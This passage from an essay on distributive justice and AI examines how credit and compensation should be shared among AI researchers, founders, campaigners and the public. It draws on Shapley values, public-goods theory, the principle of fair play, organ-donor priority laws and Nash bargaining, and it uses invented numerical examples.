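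The Shapley value still doesn't capture some of the things people care about when they give credit, such as whether someone did the work. In Sempere's hiring example, a job is worth 100 and the organisation has three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets about 8, including the two who never started. By the same reasoning, the rival company in the table gets 10 even if it built nothing.

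Effort makes no difference either. If Phil notices thirty puppies drowning and shouts, and Emma spends three hours pulling them out while he watches, they each get credit for saving fifteen. If a rock falling into the pond had alerted her instead, she would get credit for all thirty, because most people would not count a rock as a participant. Someone who published an early warning about AI that inspired the researcher to spend a decade on her method is a lot like Phil.

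The hardest part is estimating how the future would have turned out if only some of the contributors had worked on AI. A full calculation needs an estimate for every possible group, and a hundred contributors can form about 10³⁰ groups. Computers can get a good approximation from a sample of the groups, but each estimate would still be about a history that never happened.

The Shapley value can help catch inflated claims, but it can't establish exactly what share of the future the researcher earned. If fifty founders, funders and scientists each claim responsibility for a tenth of the good outcome, at least some of them are wrong.

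### What everybody inherited

The list of participants can also include people who have died. The researcher's method relied on centuries of mathematics, and the founder's systems learned from text that millions of people had written. US Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI comes from "our collective intelligence", that companies took it mostly without permission or payment, and that the wealth should therefore benefit everyone. He proposes a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, paid with half of their stock.

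This is a new use of an older argument. In the Boston Review, Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, compared the richest countries with the poorest and concluded that a society's shared resources, including its knowledge and institutions, produce about 90% of income in the rich ones. He thought this could justify a flat income tax of 90%, to return the money to its real owners. *Unjust Deserts* (Alperovitz and Daly, 2008) reaches a similar figure by looking at inherited knowledge. Democracy Uprising's *Spreading the Wealth* (2008) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who asked whether General Electric owed more to its chief executives or to Einstein, Faraday and Newton.

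The usual reply is that everybody inherited this knowledge and hardly anybody did anything with it. The bus driver could have read the same papers as the founder, so the inheritance can't explain why only the founder built the systems. Whatever does explain it seems to belong to the founder. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, argues that Alperovitz and Daly's case for redistribution does not follow, even though innovators do build on earlier knowledge.

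The Shapley value helps show when the reply is good. If the inheritance counts as a single participant that every builder needs, and only one company in the world could have done the rest, the company and the inheritance each get half the credit. If any one of nine companies could have done it, the inheritance gets 90% and each company gets about 1%. So a founder's claim is strong if his abilities were very rare, but weak if many others could have done the same work. A founder who defends his haste by saying that somebody else would have built the same thing anyway gives up most of his claim to credit.

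Money and organisation were scarcer than access to the papers. In *Capital Without Justification*, the blogger vizierprime accepts that governments and universities might not have moved as fast as private companies, and that this gives investors some claim. But vizierprime adds that their return should match the value of bringing everything together, not the value that public science and other people's data produced.

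Faraday and many others who contributed to the inheritance are dead, so someone else would have to collect the share credited to inherited knowledge. If everyone alive gets an equal part of it, it becomes part of the common share that the bus driver gets anyway, and less remains for premiums of any kind. That would reduce the researcher's premium as well as the founder's, since she also relied on other people's mathematics.

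If people deserve money because companies used their writing without paying, the money should go to the writers, and a prolific novelist should get more than a bus driver who has never published anything. People's Policy Project (2026), which defends the Sanders plan, values the stock at over $1 trillion. Splitting $1 trillion among a hundred million writers would give each of them $10,000. Splitting it among the 340 million Americans the plan is meant to benefit would give each about $2,900. But the writers lived all over the world, as Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026) stresses, and an equal share for everyone on Earth would be $125.

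The argument also applies to much more than AI. Bakers didn't invent bread, and few people think that bakers owe most of their income to the descendants of whoever did. Simon accepted that the argument applies this widely, since his tax would have fallen on all income. The best reason to apply it to AI companies alone is probably that people's writing went directly into the companies' products, which then compete with the people who wrote it.

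### Contributors who may have done harm

So far the founder's contribution has been positive, however small, but he may also have done damage. Suppose his system would have caused harm worth 100, and the researcher's method prevented it. By the counterfactual measure, she contributed 100 and he did no harm, because she was there to stop it. The Shapley value gives her 50 and him minus 50. These add up to 0, which is correct, since the world ended up where it started. A single company that created the danger and then removed it would therefore get nothing, which matters when a company asks for credit for making its own systems safe.

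The excuse that somebody else would have done it also works less well for harm. In one of Sempere's examples, ten people independently copy a dangerous AI model and release it, and any one release would have done all the damage. Each person can say that their release made no difference, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the damage.

Usually nobody will know whether a founder did more good than harm, even afterwards, because he may have made both the best and the worst outcomes more likely. Here is one set of invented odds.

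| Outcome | Without his company | With his company |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 60% | 75% |
| AI stalls and life goes on much as before | 35% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 10% |

He added 15 points to the chance of a very good outcome and 5 points to the chance of catastrophe. Compared with life going on as before, he helped on balance only if a catastrophe would be less than three times as bad as the very good outcome would be good. Many people would say it is far worse, though someone dying of cancer in 2028 might disagree. If he added only 1 point to the chance of catastrophe, the threshold would be fifteen times. Informed people disagree about such estimates by much more than a few points. Wei Dai, for example, objects to windfalls for AI founders because he thinks they raised the risk.

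If the founder goes ahead and everyone is still alive in 2045, their survival will be only weak evidence that the critics were wrong about the danger. Suppose that in 2025 a neutral person gave even odds to two theories, one on which the chance of catastrophe was 2% and one on which it was 30%. Survival was likely on both theories, so seeing that everyone survived should raise this person's confidence in the reassuring theory from 50% to only about 58%.

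Judging contributors by the result would therefore reward some people for reckless acts that happened to turn out well. No penalty would balance those rewards, because if the gamble had failed, nobody would have been left to hold the founder responsible, and a selfish person could anticipate that. Courts and employers often judge people by what was reasonable to expect at the time. A surgeon who performs a sensible operation has done nothing wrong if the patient dies, but the man who sped through the village with the medicine did wrong even though he hit nobody.

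The same standard can be built into the Shapley value by averaging each person's share over every way that events might have gone, including the catastrophes, weighted by how likely each one was. The founder's average then includes his share of the bad futures as well as the good ones.

The fund has to decide whose estimate of the risk to use. If it uses each contributor's own, it will pay the most to people who were sure that nothing could go wrong. A founder who sincerely put the risk at one in a thousand would receive more than one who had thought about it carefully and put it at one in ten. It seems fairer to use the estimate a careful person would have made from the evidence available at the time, although careful people in 2025 disagreed enormously.

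The campaigner has to pass the same test. Her eighteen-month delay gave testers time to find a dangerous fault, so she did very well if we judge by the result. But about 60 million people die every year, or 90 million in eighteen months. If the delayed system would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, the delay led to 9 million deaths. A reduction of just over a tenth of a percentage point in the chance that eight billion people die would save as many lives on average. Anyone who shared the founder's private estimate of one in ten could reasonably have expected a delay for testing to reduce the risk by at least that much. Someone who thought the system was harmless would have expected the delay to do only harm.

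The founder's estimate is also the best evidence against him, because he went ahead despite it. But he gave it only in private emails, which a fund would need to find in order to judge him by it.

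## Public goods: what do those who benefit owe those who paid?

We may never know exactly what the researcher achieved, but she knows roughly what she gave up. A claim to be compensated for that loss is therefore easier to check than a claim to a share of the credit. There is also an old argument for compensating her: if a few people bear the burden of providing something everyone enjoys, the others should take on their share.

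### Why people pay for too little safety

*Lindahl Equilibrium*, a set of economics notes from the University of Arizona, gives the example of five women who own homes on a lake with a mosquito problem. Spraying costs $40 a tankful. The first tankful would be worth about $30 to Amy, who cares the most, and about $18 to Eve, who cares the least. Together, the five would value it at about $120, three times the cost. But if each woman decides separately, nobody buys any, because it isn't worth $40 to any one of them.

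The American economist Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954 (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). Someone buying a sandwich only needs to compare the price with their own benefit, because nobody else will eat it. A group buying a public good should keep buying until one more unit is worth only its price to all the members combined. For the five women, that happens at 16 tankfuls.

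An AI company considering whether to spend more on safety is in Amy's position. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) that the company pays the cost while much of the benefit goes to others, and that companies and countries can all hope to rely on someone else's spending. Exploratory research probably suffers most, since a lab must pay for it in advance and its rivals can use the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests compulsory insurance as a partial remedy. If the AI companies jointly owned the insurer, the law would in effect force them to fund safety research together, much as a homeowners' association can bill all five women for the spray.

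Sometimes one member of a group values a public good enough to pay for all of it. If Amy were richer or itched more, the first tankful might be worth $50 to her. She would then buy it for her own sake, and the other four would benefit without paying. A founder who made his AI systems safe to protect his own life and fortune would be in the same position.

The wealth that AI creates isn't a public good in the way safety is, because somebody could easily exclude the bus driver from it. Inventions can be withheld or shared, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) show in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Other doctors might have used them to save women and babies who died during that time. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo,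 invented the modern seat belt, and the company let every other manufacturer use the design for free.

A theory of public goods might help the researcher, because she could not have charged the bus driver for safety. The founder doesn't need one to get paid, since he can charge customers for whatever his systems produce.

### The principle of fair play

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was the first to state the argument concisely, in 1955. When people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint project, he wrote, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefited. Rawls developed the idea in 1964 by imagining a just scheme that benefits its members, requires some sacrifice from each, and works only if nearly everyone cooperates. Somebody who does nothing can still enjoy the results. Rawls thought that anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme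 has a duty to do their part, and that someone who doesn't is a free rider.

Nozick's best-known argument against a duty to contribute to schemes you benefit from concerns a public address system. Your 364 neighbours find one and use it to run a daily programme of music, news and funny stories. They assign each adult, including you, one day to run it. You sometimes open your window and enjoy the programme. After 138 days your turn comes, and you would rather have had no entertainment at all than give up a day. Nozick thought you plainly had no duty to take your turn. If people could create debts by handing out benefits that nobody asked for, they could throw books into your house and then demand payment.

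The bus driver could say much the same to the researcher. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, replies that Nozick overlooks the difference between receiving a benefit and accepting it. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer, you have benefited without accepting anything. But suppose Jones's neighbourhood votes to dig a well because the tap water has turned yellow. Jones votes against it, says nothing could make him agree, and contributes nothing, then sneaks out every night to fetch water. He never consented to the scheme, but he owes his share because he went out of his way to get the benefit.

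For Simmons, people accept a benefit when they either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. This test is easy to apply to the well, which people have to visit. It is harder to apply to police patrols, whose protection people can avoid only by moving away. Simmons calls such benefits "open" and thinks that people who receive them often haven't accepted them. To accept an open benefit, people have to understand that it comes from others' cooperation and think it is worth what they would have to contribute.

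Safety from AI is about as open as a benefit can be, since the bus driver could not escape it even by emigrating. She may never have heard of the researcher. Her brother may believe AI was never dangerous and the researcher's work was a waste of time. On this account, neither owes the researcher anything. But if the bus driver reads a history of the period and decides she would gladly have paid $100, she starts to look as if she has accepted the benefit.

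The founder looks more like Jones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that AI developers set out to collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, rather than passively enjoying it. There is less doubt about charging the founder for using that knowledge than about charging the bus driver for safety, and under fair play the founder may owe more than anyone owes him.

It is also unclear whether AI contributors ever had a joint project. Researchers who shared their results and agreed on common standards come fairly close. But the founder was racing his rival while the campaigner tried to stop both of them, so it would be strange for all three to claim that the public owes them for cooperating. Rawls's condition that nearly everybody must take part also fails, since a few thousand people might have been enough. Simmons gives a good reason to drop that condition, though.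 If a town bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, watering your own lawn is still unfair, even if half the town could do so without lowering the pressure.

### Goods that everybody needs

George Klosko, an American political philosopher, thinks people can owe their share for a benefit they never accepted. *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (Klosko 2020) sets out three conditions: the good must be worth what recipients have to do for it, anybody must need it for a satisfactory life, and the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly. His standard example is national defence. Anne can't refuse the protection of her country's army, but she needs it as much as anyone, so she owes a contribution to the people who provide it.

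Not dying in an AI catastrophe easily meets the first two conditions, so Klosko's version is the most favourable to contributors. Nozick's neighbours are a poor comparison because hardly anyone needs the amusing stories they broadcast over a loudspeaker.

Critics such as John Horton and Leslie Green accept that Anne has a duty but explain it differently. They think everyone, whether or not they have benefited, has a duty to help provide essential goods to people in general. Klosko replies with the example of Ben, who lives outside the area the army protects. If neither Ben nor Anne contributes, Anne seems more at fault, which suggests that receiving the benefit matters.

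He seems to be right about Ben, but the disagreement greatly affects what the researcher is owed. If the bus driver's duty is to help keep everyone safe, then in 2045 she should pay taxes to keep AI systems safe in 2046, and she owes nothing for the 2020s. She owes the researcher something only if she has a duty to repay. Klosko's example differs somewhat, because the army is asking Anne to join in, not to pay for a war that ended before she was born.

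Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, compares defence, which a country needs every day, with trimming a neighbourhood's trees, which might need doing once in ten years. Ferdinand, who arrives after the trimming is finished, has a strong case for doing extra work in the community garden instead. Similarly, if AI was dangerous for only a few years, the bus driver may be able to choose how to repay the researcher, for example by looking after somebody else's children. She has less choice if keeping AI safe is a permanent job.

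In an example from the same paper, Clara's neighbours spend a weekend trimming the trees and then tell her to paint the firehouse red in return. Even if painting takes no more effort than trimming, Klosko thinks the demand is unfair, because her neighbours chose a job that suited them and she had no say. People also tend to overrate their own efforts and justify whatever benefits them. He would settle such disagreements by democratic vote. So if the contributors of 2045 decided for themselves what they were owed, the bus driver could fairly refuse their demands until the public had voted on them.

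### A good that costs 60

Suppose ten people would each gain 10 from a good that costs 60. Together they would gain 100, so the good is worth having. One of them pays the full 60 and ends at minus 50, while the other nine end at plus 10. The table shows what happens if each of the nine then pays her something.

| Each of the nine pays | The payer ends at | Each of the nine ends at |
|---|---|---|
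| 0 | −50 | +10 |
| 6 | +4 | +4 |
| 8 | +22 | +2 |
| 10 | +40 | 0 |

If the other nine each pay her 6, she gets 54 back and has spent 6, the same as everyone else. All ten end up 4 ahead, and nobody can complain of paying more than their share.

If each of the nine pays more than about 6.67, they cover the entire cost and she enjoys the good for free. The complaint against free riders then applies to her. Nobody ends up worse off even if the nine pay 8 or 9 each, so she might persuade them to agree to it. But fair play justifies a net gain of only 4 for her, so she would need an argument about bargaining, desert or incentives to justify more.

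Some payments that look like premiums are really repaid costs. Suppose a project costs 30 and has a 50% chance of giving each of ten people 10. If everyone chips in 3 at the start, each gains 2 on average. If one person pays all 30 and the others repay her only if the project works, they need to pay her 6 each for her to gain the same 2 on average. She receives 54 from them if it works, which is 24 more than she spent, but loses the whole 30 if it fails.

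This supports a larger payment to people who took on the risk themselves, scaled to the odds they faced when they started. A donor who spent $1 million on a project with a one-in-five chance of success could reasonably ask for about $5 million if it worked. A fund that also repaid people whose projects failed would only need to give her $1 million, and Ruth, whose technique didn't work, would get her money back too.

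### Charging people what it is worth to them

Equal payments are fair when everyone benefits equally, but the women on the lake don't. In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging people different prices for the same public good, depending on how much they value it. According to the University of Arizona, Amy would pay $14 a tankful, the next three women $11, $8 and $5, and Eve $2, for a total of $40. At her own price, each woman wants 16 tankfuls, so they all agree on how much to buy. Amy pays $224 and Eve pays $32, and each of them ends up $128 better off than with no spray.

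Lindahl prices change who pays, but the spraying firm still receives $640 for spraying that costs $640. The one exception, generally, is a supplier with unusually low costs, which makes a profit as in any market. If one firm could do ten of the tankfuls for $30 each while the rest cost $40, it would still charge $40 and keep an extra $100. By analogy, a researcher who did for $1 million what the next-best team would have done for $3 million could keep $2 million. That premium depends on what the alternative would have cost, and would be the same whether her work saved ten people or ten billion.

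The more important effect is on the founder. Suppose he is the payer in the ten-person example, and the good is worth 70 to him because he has so much to lose. If everyone pays in proportion to their benefit, his share of the 60 is 26.25 and each of the others owes 3.75. Together they would repay him about 34, instead of the 54 he would get with equal shares. Simmons also thinks that burdens should be proportionate to benefits, so the people who benefited most should pay the most. If the founder owns a thousand galaxies in 2045 and the bus driver owns one, the founder should probably pay most of the cost of safety.

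Samuelson thought Lindahl's idea was unworkable because people would not take their prices as given. Eve can lower her price by claiming she likes mosquitoes. In 2045, anyone could avoid paying by claiming they had never worried about AI, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. By then the safety would already exist, so these lies would not reduce the supply, but they would shift the cost to people who told the truth.

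### Putting donors at the front of the queue

Some countries already favour people who helped to supply something scarce. Israel passed a law in 2008 that gives people who have signed an organ donor card priority if they need an organ themselves, and the priority took effect in April 2012. Patients get 3.5 points if they donated an organ while alive or agreed to donate a dead relative's organs, 2 if they signed a card at least three years before joining the waiting list, and 1 if a parent, child or sibling signed one, according to *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*. *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law* describes the points as a tie-breaker between patients with similar medical needs.

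The law was mainly meant to increase organ donation, but it also appealed to people's sense of fairness, because many Israelis had been willing to receive organs but not to give them. *Incentivizing Authorization for Deceased Organ Donation With Organ Allocation Priority* (Stoler, Kessler and colleagues, 2016) covers the 2,244 cases between 1998 and 2015 in which families were asked to donate an adult resident's organs. Families agreed 45.0% of the time before the publicity campaigns and 55.1% of the time afterwards. Nearly all the rise came from the families of people who had never signed a card.

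This is decent evidence that the rule worked, though Israel's number of deceased donors per million people hardly changed, averaging 9.0 a year in 2006–2010 and 9.2 in 2011–2015. Stoler and colleagues prefer the consent rate because the number of donors also depends on factors unrelated to the law. They had no comparison country, and the effect looked weaker, though still significant, when they allowed for a steady trend over time. But Kessler and Roth (2011), in *Organ Allocation Policy and the Decision to Donate*, also found in a laboratory game that priority made people more willing to register, which makes coincidence less likely.

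About 30% of the Israelis who received transplants in 2014 got their organs because of their priority, and Ynetnews' *For the first time in five years, Israel's organ transplant waiting list shrinks* (2026) reports that priority moved 131 patients up the list in 2025. Signing a card takes a few minutes and a transplant can save the signer's life, so the rule gives people far more than they put in, which makes it the best real precedent for a premium.

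Israel's organ donor scheme differs from a premium for AI contributors because any adult in Israel can sign the card and the government announced the reward beforehand, so people who miss out have usually had a fair chance to qualify. The bus driver had no such chance to become a safety researcher. The extra point a patient gets through a sister is also hard to defend as fairness, since the patient did nothing for it. It is an incentive for families, and AI premiums that passed to a founder's children would need the same kind of defence.

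Living kidney donors have a stronger claim. In the United States, they get priority for a kidney from a deceased donor if their remaining one fails, which makes up for the spare they gave away. Few of them ever need it, so the rule has little effect on other patients. Some countries also repay living donors' expenses, including lost wages, while almost every country forbids paying them for the kidney itself. This is the distinction between repaying a cost and paying a premium, but lawmakers drew it mostly because they were worried about a trade in organs, and that worry doesn't justify underpaying researchers.

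A third case comes from medical research. In 2020 a group of ethicists and doctors led by Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that people who had taken part in trials of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments should have some priority for them, because they had taken a risk that helped future patients and a reward might persuade others to volunteer. As in Israel, participation would only have broken ties between patients with a similar outlook, so a patient who was likely to benefit more would still have gone first.

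No one can give the researcher priority for protection from being killed by AI. She could get priority for a scarce medical treatment that AI had made possible, but only while it was scarce.

### What did AI contributors give up?

Fair play means repaying contributors' costs, so it matters whether AI contributors had any. Some gained from the work from the beginning, while others were worse off for years because of it. The table reuses the earlier figures for Ruth and the founder, and the rest are invented.

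| Contributor | Could have earned or kept | Received | Left to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, fifteen years at a charity | $4.5 million | $0.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Campaigner, eight years on half pay | $480,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Donor | $5 million | nothing | $5 million |
| Safety engineer at an AI company, ten years | $3 million | $8 million | nothing |
| Founder | $10 million | $200 billion | nothing |

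The safety engineer may have done more good than Ruth and the campaigner put together, but the public owes her nothing for her costs, because her employer more than covered them. This is the main difference between fair play and paying people for their contribution.

Lost health is harder to quantify. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI train its systems to avoid such content, and that some of them said the work had left them mentally scarred. Under fair play, these workers have a better claim than most of the engineers, though few people would list them as heroes. If medicine in 2045 can treat the harm, they should receive treatment first and money second.

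Some people gave up money by declining to invest in AI companies. A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* says they turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because they did not want to encourage another AI company. By the time of the comment, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. A $100,000 stake would have grown to $17 million, before accounting for dilution from new shares.

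This kind of restraint fits Hart's original idea well, since he was thinking of people who restrict their own liberty. But it doesn't follow that the public owes the commenter $17 million. Nobody knew at the time that Anthropic would do so well, and the commenter kept the $100,000 and could invest it in something else. If $1 billion was a fair price, the commenter gave up almost nothing, whereas Ruth could see exactly what she was losing every month.

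The total bill would probably be small. If 100,000 contributors averaged $1 million in unpaid costs, the total would be $100 billion, or $12.50 for each of eight billion people. With ten million contributors, it would be $1,250 each, less than seven hours' worth of the citizens' dividend that *AI 2040* imagines for 2035. The bus driver could easily pay that, and the founder, who has no unpaid costs, would pay too.

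## Bargaining: what could builders and the public fairly agree on?

Repaying costs leaves the founder with nothing extra, and he may feel that this ignores his bargaining position. He had something the public wanted, and people who do can usually name a price. Nobody negotiated with him on the bus driver's behalf, but we can ask what the two sides would have agreed on if somebody had, and whether she has any reason to honour such a deal.

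### Splitting the gain

The American mathematician John Nash worked out the standard answer. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who could both gain by working together, in more than one way. What each of them gets if they fail to agree is the disagreement point. Nash wanted a rule for choosing a deal that met four conditions:

- The two people never settle for a deal when another one would be better for both.
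- If their positions are identical, they do equally well.
- The result does not depend on the scale we use to measure each person's satisfaction.
- If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they still choose it after somebody crosses some of the other deals off the list.

Only one rule meets all four. If the two people would get $d_1$ and $d_2$ without a deal, they choose the deal whose payoffs $x_1$ and $x_2$ make this product as large as possible:

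$$(x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2)$$

Each bracket is what one person gains from a deal. When both sides value every extra unit of money equally, the rule gives them equal gains.

Suppose the builders and the public have 100 to divide. If they can't agree, the builders get 10, perhaps by selling a little of their technology elsewhere, and the public gets 0. A deal therefore creates an extra 90. If they split that equally, the builders get 55 and the public gets 45. The product of their gains is then 2,025, compared with 2,000 if they split the 100 evenly or 60–40 in the builders' favor.

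Some economists doubt the fourth condition. Suppose a law capped the builders' share at 55. Nash's rule would still give them 55, even though the cap lowers the most they could get while the public could still get as much as 90. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of conditions, which lead to a rule that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Without the cap, their rule also gives the builders 55. With the cap, the builders could gain at most 45 and the public at most 90. Each side gets two-thirds of its largest possible gain, so the builders end up with 40 and the public with 60.

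The number of negotiators matters much more. Both calculations treat the builders as one party and the public as another. Suppose instead that 1,000 people negotiate separately and each has a veto. Ten are builders, who would have 1 each without a deal, and the rest would have nothing. Nash's rule for larger groups again gives everyone the same gain, which is now 0.09 each. The ten builders together get 10.9 instead of 55. As with the Shapley value, somebody has to decide who the participants are before applying the formula.

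Nash's rule also favours whoever is less afraid of losing. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives an example that fits the builders and the public quite well. Neither side gets anything without a deal. One side values every unit equally, but the other needs the first few units so badly that going from 0 to 25 matters as much to it as going from 25 to 100. Nash's rule gives the needier side about 33 of the 100 units, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives it 38.

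This is believable as a forecast, since a company with plenty of cash can wait through long talks and a frightened public can't. But the bus driver's greater need is an odd reason to give her less. Nash was trying to work out what rational people of equal bargaining skill should expect to get. Kıbrıs points out that the same rule can also serve as advice, like an arbitrator's ruling. However, a good forecast of what people will accept may be bad advice about what they should receive.

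### Payment for not doing harm

Now suppose the builders don't need the public's agreement. If the talks fail, they can go ahead with a system they have not made safe. They still get 10, but the public ends up at minus 40.

| If talks fail, builders get | If talks fail, the public gets | Builders' share of the deal | Public's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| 10 | −40 | 75 | 25 |
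| 10 | −100 | 105 | −5 |
| −60 | −40 | 40 | 60 |

In the second row, a deal makes the two sides better off by 130 in total, so each gains 65 and the builders get 75. The builders have done no more work than in the first row, and there is still only 100 to divide. Their premium over an even split has risen from 5 to 25 because they can hurt the public. Each unit of harm they can threaten adds half a unit to their share. If they could do 100 units of harm, they would get everything the AI produced and another 5 that the public already had.

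Nobody would call the extra 20 a reward for a contribution. A gang that offers not to burn down a shop is selling the shopkeeper something she values, and it may well be rational for her to pay.

Nash's original paper left out cases like this because it assumed that neither person could affect the other without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where threats matter. The extension helps predict what happens when one side can do damage, but it can't tell us whether the result is fair, because the calculation uses only the payoffs. Kıbrıs mentions this as a standing criticism of the whole approach. Two negotiations with the same payoffs always get the same answer, even if a flood would cause the minus 40 in the first and the other negotiator would cause it in the second.

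The last row of the table shows the weakness of the builders' threat. An unsafe system could kill the founder as well as the bus driver. If going ahead unsafely would harm him more than the public, the threat lowers his share to 40 and stops being believable. But Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly than in Nash's one-off setting. If a company has already released several systems over public objections, the public can expect it to do so again, even without an explicit threat.

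### Where should the bargaining start?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining between self-interested people, so he had to choose a disagreement point, meaning what each side gets if they reach no deal. Some theorists started from how people would fare if everybody did whatever suited them, and others from the worst that each side could threaten. Gauthier rejected both. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier thought nobody may make others worse off, except when they have to in order to avoid becoming worse off themselves, and that advantages gained by breaking this rule do not count when the bargaining starts.

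To apply the rule, we compare how the bus driver would do with how she would have done if the builders had not been there. Without them, she and the rest of the public would have been at 0, so the builders can't use the minus 40, and they get 55 again.

Gauthier also had a practical reason. He imagined masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves agree to go on serving them. The slaves are better off accepting, because the beatings stop. But once they are free, they have no reason to keep serving, since all they received was an end to treatment the masters had no right to inflict. In the same way, the public might promise the builders 75 in 2030 and then refuse to hand over the last 20 in 2045, when the danger has passed.

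Critics often object that a selfish founder has no reason to accept Gauthier's rule. If he has the power to go ahead unsafely, he loses 20 by giving it up. Gauthier answered that people will refuse to cooperate with someone who takes advantage of them, but this only deters the founder if the others are strong enough to refuse. The rule looks like a moral belief that Gauthier had to assume before any bargaining began. That is a serious problem for a theory meant to derive morality from self-interest, but it matters much less to someone who already thinks extortion is wrong and only wants to know how to divide 100.

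The rule may also be too weak. Lehning stresses that it forbids making people worse off but allows leaving them without help. Suppose a careless rival creates the danger, and only the founder can prevent it. The numbers are again 10 and minus 40, but the public would be at minus 40 without the founder, so he isn't threatening anyone and Gauthier's rule lets him bargain for 75.

Many people would still say that the founder was exploiting an emergency, and courts have sometimes taken that view of similar bargains. In an English case from 1903, the master of a tug told a ship in danger that it could have "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, but the judge set the deal aside and awarded the tug £200. The tug's crew deserved decent payment for useful work, but the judge would not let them charge whatever a desperate man would promise. A similar judge in 2045 might give the founder something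 for protecting people from his rival. But if the rival was in a hurry only because of the founder, each of them was part of the danger that the other claims to have prevented.

The exception for self-protection is also easy to stretch, since almost any founder can say that slowing down would have ruined his company.

The public can make threats too. If it threatened to jail the builders for work that harmed nobody, leaving them at minus 30, their share would fall from 55 to 35. Gauthier's rule excludes this threat for the same reason it excludes the builders'. But refusing to let someone test a dangerous system next door makes him no worse off than if he had no neighbours. The public can therefore bargain with its power to refuse, and the campaigner spent her career trying to persuade it to do so.

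### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Even if everyone agreed to ignore threats, the founder might sincerely think 60 was a fair share for him while the bus driver thought it was 50. Economists study this kind of disagreement with the ultimatum game, which two people play only once. An experimenter offers them $10, and one proposes how to divide it. The other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing.

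A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, but real people usually don't. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky quotes acceptance rates from one paper and proposes a rule for what a responder should do. The table converts both to shares of 100.

| Offer to the responder | How often people accept | Proposer's average | How often Yudkowsky's rule accepts | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
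| 50 | 96% | 48.0 | 100% | 50.0 |
| 40 | 79% | 47.4 | 83.2% | 49.9 |
| 30 | 45% | 31.5 | 71.2% | 49.8 |
| 20 | 27% | 21.6 | 62.2% | 49.8 |
| 10 | 20% | 18.0 | 55.2% | 49.7 |

Against ordinary people, proposers do best on average by offering half, though offering 40 is nearly as good. About 85% of proposers offer at least 40. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted 40 about 92% of the time. That was a little too forgiving, because proposers made more on average by offering them 40 (55.2) than by offering them half (49.5).

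People also care about how an offer came about. Responders accept an offer of $2 much more often when the experimenter has not allowed the proposer to offer more. So their decision depends on whether the proposer chose to be mean as well as on the size of the share, and Nash's formula does not account for that choice.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder always accepts an offer at least as good as the split she considers fair. She accepts a worse offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer expects to make less than he would from a fair one. Suppose she thinks 50 of 100 is fair and he offers her 40. He keeps 60 if she accepts, so if she accepted five times in six, he would average 50, the same as from a fair offer. She therefore accepts slightly less often than that, and he averages slightly less than 50.

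Always refusing low offers would also discourage them, but then two people whose ideas of fairness differed by a dollar would both get nothing. Always accepting them would encourage everyone to offer her $1. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she still gets her $40 most of the time from someone who honestly disagrees about what is fair.

The rule came from a similar idea that Yudkowsky posted in 2013 in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. There, people accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, suggested in reply that each side should receive what the other side thinks it deserves. If the founder thinks a 60–40 split in his favor is fair and the public thinks 50–50 is, he gets 50, the public gets 40, and the remaining 10 is wasted. Armstrong's version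 wastes less than Yudkowsky's, but under it nobody loses anything by claiming a bit too much. One commenter objected that people who lose nothing by being mean will sometimes be mean.

The rule can also deal with the builders' threat. Suppose the public thinks 55 is fair for the builders, but they demand 75 and threaten to go ahead unsafely if they don't get it. They get 75 if the public accepts and 10 if it refuses, so they would average 55 if the public accepted 9 times in 13. The public should therefore accept slightly less often than that. If the builders know this and care only about their average, they may as well ask for 55.

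If the builders make the demand anyway, the public gets about 5 on average under this policy, when it could have had 25 by giving in. And if a refusal could mean that everybody dies, no sensible government would risk a 31% chance of refusing just to get a better bargain, and the builders would know that. The policy works much better when a refusal costs only money, such as when a government decides whether to give a company a permit for its next data centre. A government could hardly make those decisions by rolling dice in public, but it may not need to. If the company can't predict how angry voters will be, it already can't be sure a greedy demand will succeed.

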